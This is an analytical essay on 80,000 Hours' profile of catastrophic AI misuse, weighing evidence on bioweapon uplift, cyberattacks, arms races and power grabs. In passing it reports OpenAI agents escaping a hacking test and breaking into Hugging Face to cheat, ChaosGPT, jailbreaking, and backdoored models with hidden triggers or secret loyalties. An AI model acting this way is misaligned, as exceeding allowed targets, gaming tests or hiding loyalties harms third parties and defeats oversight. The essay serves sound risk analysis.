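# The 80,000 Hours problem profile on catastrophic AI misuse

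## What the profile is and what it counts as misuse

80,000 Hours' *Catastrophic AI misuse* (2025) is a short article about the danger that people will use advanced artificial intelligence to make weapons of mass destruction before anyone has built safeguards against them. 80,000 Hours, named after the number of hours in a typical working life, is a London non-profit that William MacAskill and Benjamin Todd founded in 2011. It researches which careers do the most good and gives free advice on them. The advice draws on effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and argument to try to work out how to help others most. Much of the advice appears in problem profiles, articles in which the charity makes the case for working on one world problem. 80,000 Hours compares the problems by how large they are, how neglected they are and how solvable they look.

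The misuse profile followed a change in 80,000 Hours' strategy. On 20 March 2025, Niel Bowerman (2025) announced in *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI* that the charity would put its proactive effort into one subject, the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most tasks. The version on the charity's own site, 80,000 Hours' *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), followed in April. The staff thought that companies could plausibly build AGI by 2030, that laws and norms for it were not yet settled, and that few people were working on the dangers. Early in 2026 they changed "by 2030" to "within the next decade". They now think AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, though they give neither period more than a 50% chance.

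The charity called the decision a bet and accepted that it would do almost no new research on careers unrelated to AI. It would still cover older dangers that AI makes worse, such as those in biosecurity. Weapons that people build with AI's help fit that description.

80,000 Hours released the profile on 24 June 2025, credited it to "The 80,000 Hours team" and labelled it "medium-depth". The AI-narrated version lasts 18 minutes, with about two and a half minutes on bioweapons, less than one on cyberweapons, and one and a half on technologies that nobody has invented yet. The profile has no extended scenario of how an attack might unfold and no formal rating of the problem. It also doesn't discuss the use of AI by a person or small group to seize control of a state or other institution. 80,000 Hours covers these power grabs in a separate profile.

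### How misuse got its own profile

80,000 Hours first covered catastrophic misuse briefly, near the end of its main profile on AI, *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, published in August 2022. That profile mostly set out the views of Benjamin Hilton, then on the staff. Hilton wrote that the risks could arise accidentally, if researchers failed to make AI systems safe, or deliberately, for instance if AI worsened conflict between countries. Nearly all of the argument concerned AI systems that seek power against human wishes. The audio version runs for more than two and a half hours, and close to an hour of it is about power-seeking. About six minutes cover war, dangerous new technology and totalitarian government, including roughly one minute on dangerous technology, which became the whole subject of the 2025 profile.

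By August 2024, 80,000 Hours was using the term "catastrophic misuse". *Updates to our research about AI risk and careers*, a round-up of its recent work, applied the term to bioweapons, stronger authoritarian governments and changes in warfare, such as autonomous weapons and threats to nuclear deterrence. It added that working on some of these risks might do as much good as working on power-seeking AI.

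Ten months later, 80,000 Hours split up the category. *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025), published two days after the misuse profile, explains that the old heading, "risks from artificial intelligence", had mostly meant AI with goals at odds with human interests, and that more issues had since become apparent. Authoritarianism moved to the profile on power grabs, which had first appeared that April and whose current version is Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration* (2025). War in general was already covered under great power conflict. The misuse profile kept weapons and the arms races that might produce them. In July, Fenwick and Qureshi's *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* (2025) replaced the 2022 profile and covered only power-seeking, so the June article became the charity's only profile on misuse.

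80,000 Hours still uses the word "misuse" inconsistently across its site. As late as November 2026, its AI careers page, *How to use your career to reduce risks from AI*, listed totalitarian surveillance under "Catastrophic AI misuse" and also listed surveillance under extreme power concentration. In its main problem list, 80,000 Hours describes misuse more narrowly, mentioning only "malicious actors" who create new and catastrophically dangerous weapons, which fits the profile. It applies the term more loosely in its topic archive, where the thirteen items filed under misuse include a podcast episode about whether people will use AI to take power.

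### What counts as misuse

The profile itself contains no definition. The nearest thing is a warning from 80,000 Hours that "a country, group, or individual" could use weapons created with AI to cause a global catastrophe, which is an event that does severe harm across the world, whether or not humanity recovers. (An existential risk is a stricter notion: a risk of extinction, or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The charity thinks misuse could go that far.)

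Misuse in the article can be defined as harm that people cause on purpose by using an AI system. Loss of control, by contrast, is harm from AI systems that pursue goals their developers and users did not intend. The distinction matters in practice because making AI systems more faithful to their users' wishes should reduce loss of control but not misuse. It would not stop a user who wants to cause a plague, and it might even help him.

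A terrorist who asks a chatbot how to grow a virus clearly fits the definition, since he intends harm and the AI system is his means. If the chatbot tells him nothing he could not have found in a library, he has still misused it, but the world is about as safe as it was before. The added danger depends on how much better he does with AI than without it, which researchers call uplift.

A state weapons programme is harder to call "misuse", because government scientists who use the government's own AI on their assigned work aren't breaking any rules. 80,000 Hours counts it anyway, and considers large companies and major governments more likely than rogue states and terrorists to have AI that can create new weapons. "On purpose" is hard to apply here, because a government might build a new weapon purely to deter its rivals, and a false alarm might then start a war. Nobody would have intended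 that catastrophe, even though the government built the weapon deliberately. Since the charity includes arms races of this sort, it seems to treat misuse as the deliberate use of AI to obtain weapons of mass destruction, whatever the owner intends to do with them.

Suppose a research team hoping to find cures faster releases an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, and the model can also help design pathogens. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) discusses nearly this example under malicious use, because a single incautious group can make the decision for everyone else. Under the definition above, the release is reckless but is not misuse. If a stranger downloads the model and uses it to make a weapon, the stranger has misused it, though the team made that possible.

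If instead the team's own experiment goes wrong and a virus leaks, nobody has misused anything. Two of the profile's examples fit misuse poorly for the same reason. 80,000 Hours mentions the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, might create black holes, and the worry at Los Alamos in 1942 that the first nuclear test might ignite the atmosphere. Both examples show that research can be dangerous in ways nobody foresaw, but either disaster would have been an accident.

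The last case is an AI agent, a system that takes actions by itself, attacking a target nobody chose. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents got out of a test of their hacking skills and broke into another company, Hugging Face, in search of a way to cheat on the test. Chan made the distinction in the charity's newsletter, in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents hacked a private company. Here’s why it matters*: "an AI hacking something, not humans hacking with AI help." 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* also treats the attack as loss of control. That looks right. People had set the agents to hacking, but OpenAI had assigned them practice targets, and Hugging Face was not among them. If an employee had picked the company and sent the agents after it, the same break-in would have been misuse, because what matters is whether a person chose the harm, not how much of the work the AI did. Hendrycks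 and colleagues apply the same reasoning to ChaosGPT, an agent that somebody built in 2023 and instructed to "destroy humanity". It only did some research on nuclear weapons and posted a few tweets, but they class deliberately unleashing such an agent as malicious use.

Other writers define misuse differently. In *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, a report for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Martin (2024) counts any existential catastrophe caused mainly by human decisions, and excludes only those in which the AI works directly against its operators' decisions. This definition covers war, totalitarianism and what Martin calls decay, where society becomes so fragile that it may collapse without any single war or takeover. In one of his decay scenarios, companies sell AI entertainment and companionship so absorbing that social life breaks down. Martin counts this as misuse even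 though nobody in the scenario wants the outcome, and his definition also covers a reckless release that causes an existential catastrophe.

Hendrycks and colleagues sort risks by cause instead. "Malicious use" is their category for intentional causes, alongside competitive pressure, organisational accidents and AIs that escape control. It is wider than the 80,000 Hours profile in that it includes propaganda, censorship and the concentration of power, but narrower in that it leaves out military arms races, which they put under competitive pressure because the danger can arise without anyone intending it. The International AI Safety Report of 2026 also uses intention to separate malicious use from malfunctions and broader harms to society, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

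These differences cause problems when people reuse figures. Martin reports a 2019 survey in which researchers, going by the medians, put around 40% of their probability for AI risk scenarios on war, misuse and "other" combined. Quoting that figure as expert support for worrying about AI-made weapons would be misleading, because half of it was "other" and the respondents rated their confidence in their estimates at a median of 2 out of 7.

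### The argument in four premises

The 80,000 Hours profile opens with the first nuclear test, on 16 July 1945, when scientists tried out a technology that could destroy civilisation. Nobody has launched a nuclear strike since Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which 80,000 Hours attributes partly to international norms, though imperfect ones. The comparison summarises the profile's argument. Institutions had time to adapt to nuclear weapons, but they may not have time if AI produces several such weapons in quick succession.

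The dates give the worry some support. By the charity's count, only twelve years passed between the first theory of nuclear weapons and their use on Japan. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main agreement against their spread, opened for signature twenty-three years later, in 1968.

The nuclear record may not be reassuring. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how, during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, the captain and the political officer of a Soviet submarine agreed to fire a nuclear torpedo. Vasili Arkhipov, the flotilla's commander, was aboard by chance and talked the captain out of it. They conclude that luck has done more than wisdom to prevent a nuclear war. If so, the safeguards were barely good enough for a weapon that only a few governments could build, and the profile's opening is too hopeful.

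The charity does not number its premises. In order, they run like this:

1. Advanced AI will speed up science, perhaps enough to fit decades of research into a few years.
2. Faster science will yield new weapons of mass destruction, and it will make dangerous weapons easier to build.
3. Safeguards and institutions will lag behind.
4. Someone with access will use the weapons, or states will race to get them and end up in a devastating war.

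The conclusion is that AI raises the risk of a global catastrophe.

The argument depends heavily on its third premise, which concerns the relative speed of attack and defence. Faster science might give an attacker a new virus, but it might also give everyone else a vaccine, better detection and better ways of verifying treaties. So even a very large speed-up in science establishes the conclusion only if defence is also slower than attack, at least for some weapons and for long enough to matter. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, from February 2026, explicitly states that misuse becomes much more dangerous if people can build powerful new weapons faster than they can create robust protections.

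In the same article, the charity also says that malicious people could use AI to design new bioweapons or carry out sophisticated cyberattacks, even if it never replaces much human labour. For this to happen, an AI system would have to give enough help to someone who wants to do harm, and defences would have to fail to stop them. It would not require a century of progress in a decade.

The profile makes both arguments without separating them, though they need different evidence. A test in which a chatbot helps a beginner with laboratory work is relevant to the shorter argument but is very weak evidence about whether science as a whole is about to accelerate. Someone who thinks AGI is decades away can reject the strong form of the first premise and still have reason to worry about chatbots helping beginners. 80,000 Hours gives no overall probability for the conclusion on either argument.

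## How AI could lead to new weapons: biology, cyberattacks and unknown technologies

The longer of the two arguments depends on AI speeding up science as a whole. As evidence, 80,000 Hours cites GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions that non-experts can't answer even with Google. Several models had beaten human experts on it by mid-2025. 80,000 Hours also cites AlphaFold, Google's system for predicting how proteins fold, which won its creators a Nobel Prize. Its third piece of evidence is a forecast by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who expects AI to fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years.

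The GPQA questions have known answers, so a high score is weak evidence that AI can make discoveries. AlphaFold is better evidence, because it solved a problem that people had failed to solve for decades, but it covers only one part of biology. Only Amodei's forecast concerns the overall pace of discovery, which would have to rise about tenfold for the forecast to be right. Amodei runs an AI company, and his forecast is conditional on "powerful AI" arriving first.

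The profile adds the caveat that AI systems still need human direction to do science. This is out of date for purely theoretical work. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists two open problems in black hole physics that the models solved before their release in November.

The caveat has held up better for laboratory work. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) took 20 decisions from the records of real drug-discovery and genomics laboratories, gave AI agents the evidence the scientists had at the time, and asked them what to do next. The two best agents met about 41% of the grading criteria. They interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. The criteria follow what each laboratory decided, so an agent with a different but equally good idea would have lost marks. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but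 not lab experiments*, similarly reports that a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT found that researchers use AI a lot but get less help from it with laboratory experiments.

There are now some estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, reports no sustained doubling in the company's pace of progress due to AI. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that by November the testing organisation METR estimated a speed-up inside Anthropic of about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as 3. AI research mostly happens on computers, so it should be easier to accelerate than work that has to wait for cells to grow. The first premise is therefore true in a weak form, but a tenfold speed-up in biology is still a forecast.

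### Chatbots and novices

The charity worries most about biology, which AI could make more dangerous in two different ways. A chatbot can explain known methods to people who lack the training, so more people can make existing weapons. A biological design tool, meaning an AI model trained on proteins or genomes, can help an expert make something worse than anything in nature.

For chatbots, the profile relies on the Virology Capabilities Test, which the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio built to measure troubleshooting. A typical question describes or pictures a failed experiment and asks what went wrong. Virologists wrote the questions to test practical knowledge that a web search wouldn't turn up. Each question offers up to ten statements, and an answer is marked correct only if it selects every correct one. The version in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) has 279 questions, of which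 172 need images.

Virologists averaged 22.1% on a virology test, even though they had internet access and saw only questions from their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 model scored about 45% in early 2025 and beat 94% of the virologists. Claude Mythos 5.1 reached 58% in September 2026.

The test leaves out explicitly hazardous material and can't measure manual skill, so it measures relevant knowledge rather than the ability to make a weapon. It is also hard to treat any particular score as a threshold for danger, because experts who work with viruses professionally get nearly four in five questions wrong.

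80,000 Hours supports its reading of the test with an accurate but incomplete quotation from the research group Epoch AI. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, wrote that beating experts on this test lends "special credibility" to the worry about amateur bioterrorists, but they added in the same sentence that they were generally sceptical of inferring uplift from multiple-choice questions. They concluded that the existing tests gave no strong evidence that chatbots can enable amateurs to develop bioweapons. In their view, a bad score would be reassuring, but a good one is ambiguous. They still thought Anthropic was largely right to tighten its safeguards in 2025, because nobody could rule the danger out.

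To measure uplift directly, researchers have to give some people AI, withhold it from others and compare the results. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes two early attempts, an OpenAI study of 100 people and a RAND exercise in planning attacks. Neither found a statistically significant benefit from a chatbot.

Newer models do help novices a great deal with computer-based biology problems. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices eight sets of problems, with up to 13 hours for the hardest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts who had no AI on three of the four sets with a suitable comparison. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, so the novices were not using the models' full abilities.

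*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result from a real laboratory, where 153 people with minimal experience worked for 39 four-hour sessions from June to August 2025. Together, their tasks modelled the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the team's own summary, published by Active Site, says they used a virus that can't replicate by itself and is simpler to build than influenza. Half the participants could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the best models from three companies, without the usual safety filters.

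Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). But the AI group got further on most of the intermediate steps and grew cells successfully about six days sooner. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

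So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result therefore doesn't rule out a modest benefit from the models available that summer, though it makes a very large one unlikely. The trial also gave participants a working laboratory and its supplies, which a terrorist would have to obtain.

Wrong answers from the models were partly responsible for the result, which many readers had taken as proof that hands-on skill is the real barrier. SecureBio and RAND researchers later reviewed the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. One task began with choosing the right pieces of DNA on a computer. By the original count, 56 people in the AI group chose correctly, but only 12 finished the task. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that only 29 had used a combination and method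 that could have worked, which puts the success rate for the hands-on part as high as 41%. The 29 may have been more able than the rest, so the others might not have done as well with better advice. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the earlier models' mistakes.

Their SecureBio colleagues Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that ordinary laboratory skills take weeks or months to learn, while the judgement to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years. If they are right, a lack of ordinary laboratory skills is less of a safeguard than the trial seemed to suggest. Only a new trial with newer models could show how much less, and METR (2026) points out that such studies often don't fit into companies' release schedules. Even a large uplift in a trial would not mean an equally large increase in risk. According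 to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought that a future trial showing fivefold uplift would go with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

### Trained users and design tools

Richard Moulange, who works on AI and biosecurity policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, argued on the 80,000 Hours podcast in March 2026 that the field has focused on the wrong people. Novices mostly fail with or without AI, he said, and the most capable state programmes could already make pandemic viruses in the 1980s. In his view, AI helps people between these extremes most, such as a biologist with a PhD or a moderately skilled group. He compared them to software engineers, who get far more out of AI coding tools than people who have never programmed. He suspects that companies test novices partly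 because undergraduates are cheap and plentiful.

Wiblin, who interviewed him, pictured the chance of success as an S-shaped curve that rises with expertise. Advice makes the most difference on the steep middle part of the curve, and where that part falls depends on how difficult the weapon is to make. Novices might gain the most from advice on the simplest attacks, while perhaps only a state would gain much from advice on something nobody has ever made.

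Moulange's main evidence is a series of trials by Anthropic. In 2025 the company gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025). Some had only the internet, and others also had Claude without its safeguards. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports that the groups with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as those without AI. Moulange says that PhD-level users with Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, came close to the level Anthropic had set as dangerous.

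This is suggestive, but the samples are tiny, as he acknowledges, and Zhang and colleagues say the Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 trials tested novices. The scoring is also unclear. Ho and Berg noticed that Anthropic had set its threshold at five times a baseline of 25%, which would mean a score of 125%.

Anthropic's 2026 trials are more informative about trained people. According to *RSP Evaluations*, a summary of the company's results, participants who used Claude Mythos Preview to write virology protocols in April made an average of 4.3 critical errors, down from 5.6 with Opus 4.5. None produced a complete protocol. In September, Anthropic paired five PhD biologists with AI specialists and gave the teams 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Graders couldn't reliably tell the three teams of generalists from the two with plant-disease specialists, and the best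 generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure.

That supports the idea that AI helps experts work in neighbouring fields, though every team had the model, so there was no comparison group. Anthropic also found that people who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, which again favours trained users. In November, 13 of 16 participants in a trial involving viruses that infect bacteria said they could not have finished in time without Claude Mythos 5.2. Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's finding that no report so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

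Moulange is probably right that trained users gain more on difficult work, but these trials don't show it, because none gave novices and PhDs the same task with the same model. There are also far more novices, so a small improvement in each one's chances could still matter.

Design tools have made clearer progress. Moulange describes how scientists trained Evo 2, a language model for genomes, on about 15,000 viruses that infect bacteria and used it to design new ones. Some worked in the laboratory, some outperformed the best natural versions, and the most unusual differed by 7% from any known virus. These viruses don't infect people, and nobody has shown that the method would work for viruses that do. In an older example that the profile cites, researchers used a drug-discovery model to design toxic molecules. MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* reports that the model generated 40,000 in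 six hours, though only as computer designs.

Chatbots are also starting to do the work of design tools. On a test of designing RNA sequences, Claude Mythos 5.1 matched the best of 57 people from the top of the American job market in the field. Anthropic still judged that the model could not replace the rare specialists needed for a novel weapon, because it had few original ideas and poor strategic judgement. For known weapons, the company assumes as a precaution that its models could significantly help people with basic training. The evidence therefore supports the second premise more strongly for easier access to known weapons than for the creation of new ones.

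80,000 Hours also cites a 2023 survey in which 73% of AI experts had "substantial" or "extreme" concern that AI would let dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses. The survey asked 1,345 AI researchers how concerning they found each of eleven scenarios, so the 73% is not a probability. Those who ran it warned that an answer might reflect how likely a scenario was, how bad it would be, or both. False information, including deepfakes, drew the most concern, at 86%, though hardly anyone thinks deepfakes would kill more people than a plague. The respondents were also experts in AI, not in biological weapons. Someone could reasonably be extremely concerned while agreeing with Moulange's estimate of a 1% to 2% chance of an AI-enabled viral pandemic in 2026.

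### Cyberattacks

The profile treats cyberattacks as an existential threat only where they lead to the use or development of another weapon, because even the most damaging cyberattack on a whole society would come nowhere near killing everyone. Its two examples are an attack that might trigger the release of nuclear weapons and one that might let a malicious group steal the information it needs to build a bioweapon. The profile doesn't explain how either would happen or estimate how likely it is.

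The profile used phishing as its example of what AI could already do in 2025. That example now looks dated, because by September 2026 Anthropic was testing how well Claude Mythos 5.1 could exploit flaws in software, including the Firefox browser.

Models with such skills strengthen the charity's general claim that cyberattacks could give access to other dangerous technology. They don't establish that an attacker could reach a nuclear launch system, because a test on a web browser doesn't measure that.

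One reported case of misuse resembles the other pathway. In November 2025, Anthropic said that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to try to break into about thirty organisations, including chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and had succeeded in a few cases. The AI carried out most of the operation, which was for espionage, and Anthropic did not report any theft of weapons information. A group that did steal such information would still have to use it successfully in a laboratory, where the novices of 2025 struggled, so the theft would most help people who already had some training.

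Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) acknowledges that the model's cyber abilities could cause serious damage without safeguards, and describes giving the less restricted version to people who defend critical software. Whether attackers or defenders gain more may depend on how quickly organisations can replace systems in which AI finds flaws. If they are slow, simultaneous failures in banking, power and hospitals could do severe harm across the world without threatening extinction. That would meet the profile's description of a global catastrophe, so 80,000 Hours probably understates the danger of cyberattacks by asking only whether they are existential.

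### Technologies nobody has invented

80,000 Hours admits that its last category, unknown technologies, is speculative. The only example it names is atomically precise manufacturing, which would build objects by putting individual atoms or molecules in place. It calls this scientifically plausible and thinks AI could bring it much closer. It doesn't say what weapon would result or which obstacles AI would remove, so the example shows little more than that AI could conceivably lead to a new weapon this way.

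The profile cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who in his book *The Precipice* gave odds of 1 in 30 that "unforeseen anthropogenic risks" would lead to an existential catastrophe by 2120. This category covers both accidents and deliberate harm caused by people, with or without AI. Ord gave a separate, higher figure for AI systems that escape human control. AI misuse could therefore account for only some unknown part of the 1 in 30. The estimate is also one careful person's judgement about dangers he couldn't, by definition, describe, so it isn't evidence that such technologies exist.

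The profile's two physics examples, the Large Hadron Collider and the first nuclear test, don't involve misuse. The test did not ignite the atmosphere, and the researchers who reviewed the collider's dangers found "no basis for any conceivable threat". 80,000 Hours fairly responds that the collider review might have found otherwise. But the reviewers were trying to prevent a disaster, and someone who wants a weapon has less reason to commission a safety review.

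Moulange gives a better example, mirror bacteria, which are hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules of life. Immune systems might not recognise them, and he considers them an extinction-level danger. Hardly anyone discussed them seriously ten years ago, and some scientists now want a worldwide moratorium. Estimates often put them at least ten years away, but the biologist George Church has warned that AI could shorten that. Researchers discovered a possible catastrophe here that they had not thought to look for, although it comes from biology and not from a new kind of physics.

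## Who would misuse AI, and the separate case of seizing power

The fourth premise requires that somebody get hold of the weapons and use them, or that governments race for them and end up at war. 80,000 Hours thinks terrorists or individuals might use such weapons to gain leverage or for ideological reasons. But it considers them, and rogue states, less likely to have AI that can create new weapons of mass destruction, because large companies and governments such as those of the US and China will probably control the best systems.

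The profile allows three exceptions. Someone might jailbreak a model by wording requests to get round its safety restrictions, steal a model and adapt it, or download an open-weight one.

### How long control lasts

The open-weight exception is the easiest to check. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured, as of 3 December 2026, how long open-weight models had taken to match proprietary models' earlier scores. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind, and Amazon Ergo was 177. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the usual lag at about four months. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) puts the lag in hacking at six to seven months.

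None of these figures measures skill in biology, where the lag could be different. But if the lag is similar, the control that 80,000 Hours relies on would last a few months. After that, anyone can download a comparable model, and its developer can neither withdraw the copies nor see what people do with them. Mozilla also reports that Washington debated a ban on open models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

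The charity's reassurance is also narrow, because it concerns AI that can create *new* weapons. A terrorist who wants a known virus may not need the best model. The evidence on uplift is stronger for known weapons, so the reassurance applies mainly to the danger with less evidence behind it.

Companies can also copy a model without stealing it, through distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. In a joint advisory, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accuse six Chinese firms of distilling American models across millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies say Moonshot used a large amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi-K3, the predecessor of the model in Raschka's comparison.

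This is one side's account of a commercial rivalry. The agencies list skills such as coding, mathematics and legal work, and don't accuse the firms of seeking help with weapons. But if the account is right, a company that keeps its own model closed may still help a rival to produce an open one. The firms also reportedly bought access through a grey market of intermediaries who hide where requests come from. A terrorist with a jailbreak might use the same intermediaries, which would make it harder for a company to identify and ban him.

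A state could more plausibly steal the model itself than a terrorist group could, so "rogue states" and terrorists fit poorly in the same category. *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues, 2020) describes a North Korean hacking unit whose work includes stealing technology for weapons of mass destruction. North Korea already has nuclear weapons, laboratories, money and professional hackers, so access to a model might be the main thing it lacks, whereas most terrorists would lack nearly everything else as well.

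### Arms races

The historical precedents 80,000 Hours cites are government weapons programmes, so they support the arms-race route better than the terrorist one. On arms races, the charity relies on a report by Boulanin and colleagues for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. The report defines strategic stability as the absence of any incentive for countries to launch a first nuclear strike or build up their nuclear forces. Stability depends on each side's confidence that it could retaliate after an attack. A government that expects a rival's AI to find or disable its missiles loses that confidence, even if it is wrong.

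Missile submarines, for example, make retaliation almost certain because they are very hard to find. Some analysts fear that large numbers of cheap underwater drones could use AI to track them. Naval experts are extremely sceptical, because seawater muffles and distorts the signals that sensors need. But countries with only a few submarines, such as China, France, India and the UK, have to send them along routes that drones could watch, and a nervous government might not wait for proof that the drones worked.

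Boulanin and colleagues suggest that such a government might race to develop its own AI, enlarge or modernise its arsenal, change its nuclear doctrine, put its weapons on higher alert or automate its launch policy. Higher alert and automation both leave less time to discover a mistake. Mistakes about AI are also easy to make, because satellites can photograph missile silos but not what software can do.

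The argument is convincing for AI in nuclear forces, which is what the institute studied. 80,000 Hours adds that similar dynamics probably apply to other weapons, such as bioweapons. That seems partly right. A government that suspects its rival of secretly developing a plague has a reason to start its own programme, and such programmes are hard to monitor from abroad. The Soviet Union kept investing in bioweapons for decades after it signed the 1972 convention against them, according to 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict*. But a plague can't destroy missiles in their silos, so fear of one doesn't create the same pressure to strike first.

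Boulanin and colleagues found it hard to imagine AI alone causing the use of nuclear weapons, and thought political tension and poor communication would matter at least as much.

### The 1 in 3 estimate

The misuse profile also cites the charity's estimate of a 1 in 3 chance of a great power war before 2050, and adds that new weapons would make such a war more likely to end in human extinction. The estimate comes from *Great power conflict*, where a note gives it as about 30%. The note counts any war with at least 1,000 battle deaths in a year and at least one of the United States, China, Russia and India on each side, so a border war between China and India could qualify.

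The profile is not forecasting World War III or widespread nuclear use here, and it treats both as much less likely. A separate estimate puts the chance that war will directly cause an existential catastrophe in the next century at between 0.05% and 2%.

The reasoning starts from the historical rate of about two great power wars per century over the past 500 years, or a 2% chance each year. If that risk stayed constant, the chance of at least one such war would be about 80% by 2100 and roughly 42% between 2023 and 2050. But there has been none since 1945, and a constant 2% risk would produce a peace that long only about one time in five. This is weak evidence that the risk has fallen, and the author's 30% is a reasonable compromise.

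Most wars are far smaller than the ones people fear. In the dataset that 80,000 Hours uses, the median war since 1816 killed 8,000 people in battle, while a few enormous wars pull the average up to 334,000. The 1 in 3 is therefore an estimate of the chance that great powers will fight at all. It doesn't measure how much AI adds to the danger, and multiplying it by a guess about AI-made weapons would give a number supported by very little evidence.

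### Ways AI could prevent a war

80,000 Hours grants that AI might also make war less likely. Better detection of launches could reduce false alarms like the one on 26 September 1983, when a satellite error led a Soviet early-warning system to report five missiles on their way from the United States. Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge, couldn't confirm whether the report was true, but he told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that nobody would start a war with only five missiles.

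A better system might never have raised the alarm. But Petrov correctly judged the alarm false partly because he knew the system's limits and distrusted it. An officer with a much more reliable system might believe it on the one occasion when it was wrong.

Boulanin and colleagues describe two American false alarms. In 1979 a simulated Soviet attack somehow got into the live warning display, and in 1980 a single computer chip failed. Both times, officers looked at the raw data and found no attack. AI might help officers check faster, but better missile detection wouldn't have prevented either fault.

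The charity also hopes that AI could help countries make agreements they can verify. AI can already help analysts search satellite images for nuclear sites and distinguish nuclear tests from earthquakes. But Boulanin and colleagues write that such systems need a lot of good data and that nobody can fully check how they reach their conclusions, so a country accused of cheating could dispute the result. Verification would be even harder for bioweapons, because a small laboratory is easier to hide than a missile base.

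80,000 Hours is uncertain whether AI will substantially raise the risk of nuclear or conventional war in the short term. This is a large concession about the arms-race route to catastrophe.

### Seizing power

A government or company with the best AI might be able to do lasting harm without a weapon of mass destruction, by using AI to take control of a country. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs*, from April 2025, describes three ways this could happen. AI developers might seize control through the systems they sell or the wealth they gain. A military leader might carry out a coup with AI-controlled weapons that, unlike soldiers, would never refuse an unlawful order. Or a political leader, elected or not, might use AI surveillance and policing to crush opponents, which the charity calls autocratisation.

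The first two pathways could involve AI systems with secret loyalties, which would appear to serve the public while serving one person or a small group. If such a system helped to train its successors, it could pass the loyalty on. As evidence that this may be possible, the charity cites an experiment in which Anthropic trained models to behave normally until a hidden trigger made them hostile, and the usual safety training didn't always remove the behaviour. That is still a long way from a system that uses its own judgement to advance somebody's interests undetected for years. Hadshar acknowledges that the hidden objectives researchers have created so far are very basic and easy to detect.

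Hadshar, a researcher at the non-profit Forethought, rewrote and widened the profile in December 2025. Besides deliberate power grabs, it now covers people who become rich enough to bypass governments, and the loss of the public's ability to understand what is happening. 80,000 Hours gives the problem its highest priority rating. It considers the problem potentially very large in scale and highly neglected, with only a few dozen people working on it, but says nobody yet knows how solvable it is. The profile is labelled "exploratory" and advises most people to keep the risk in mind for now rather than work on it directly.

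Hadshar illustrates the danger with a fictional company, Apex AI. In 2029, Apex builds AI that does AI research as well as human scientists, and its systems start to improve very quickly. Competitors, including some in China, do the same within months. The US government fears that China's industry will let it overtake the US, so the government puts all American AI development under a secret council of officials and company executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers.

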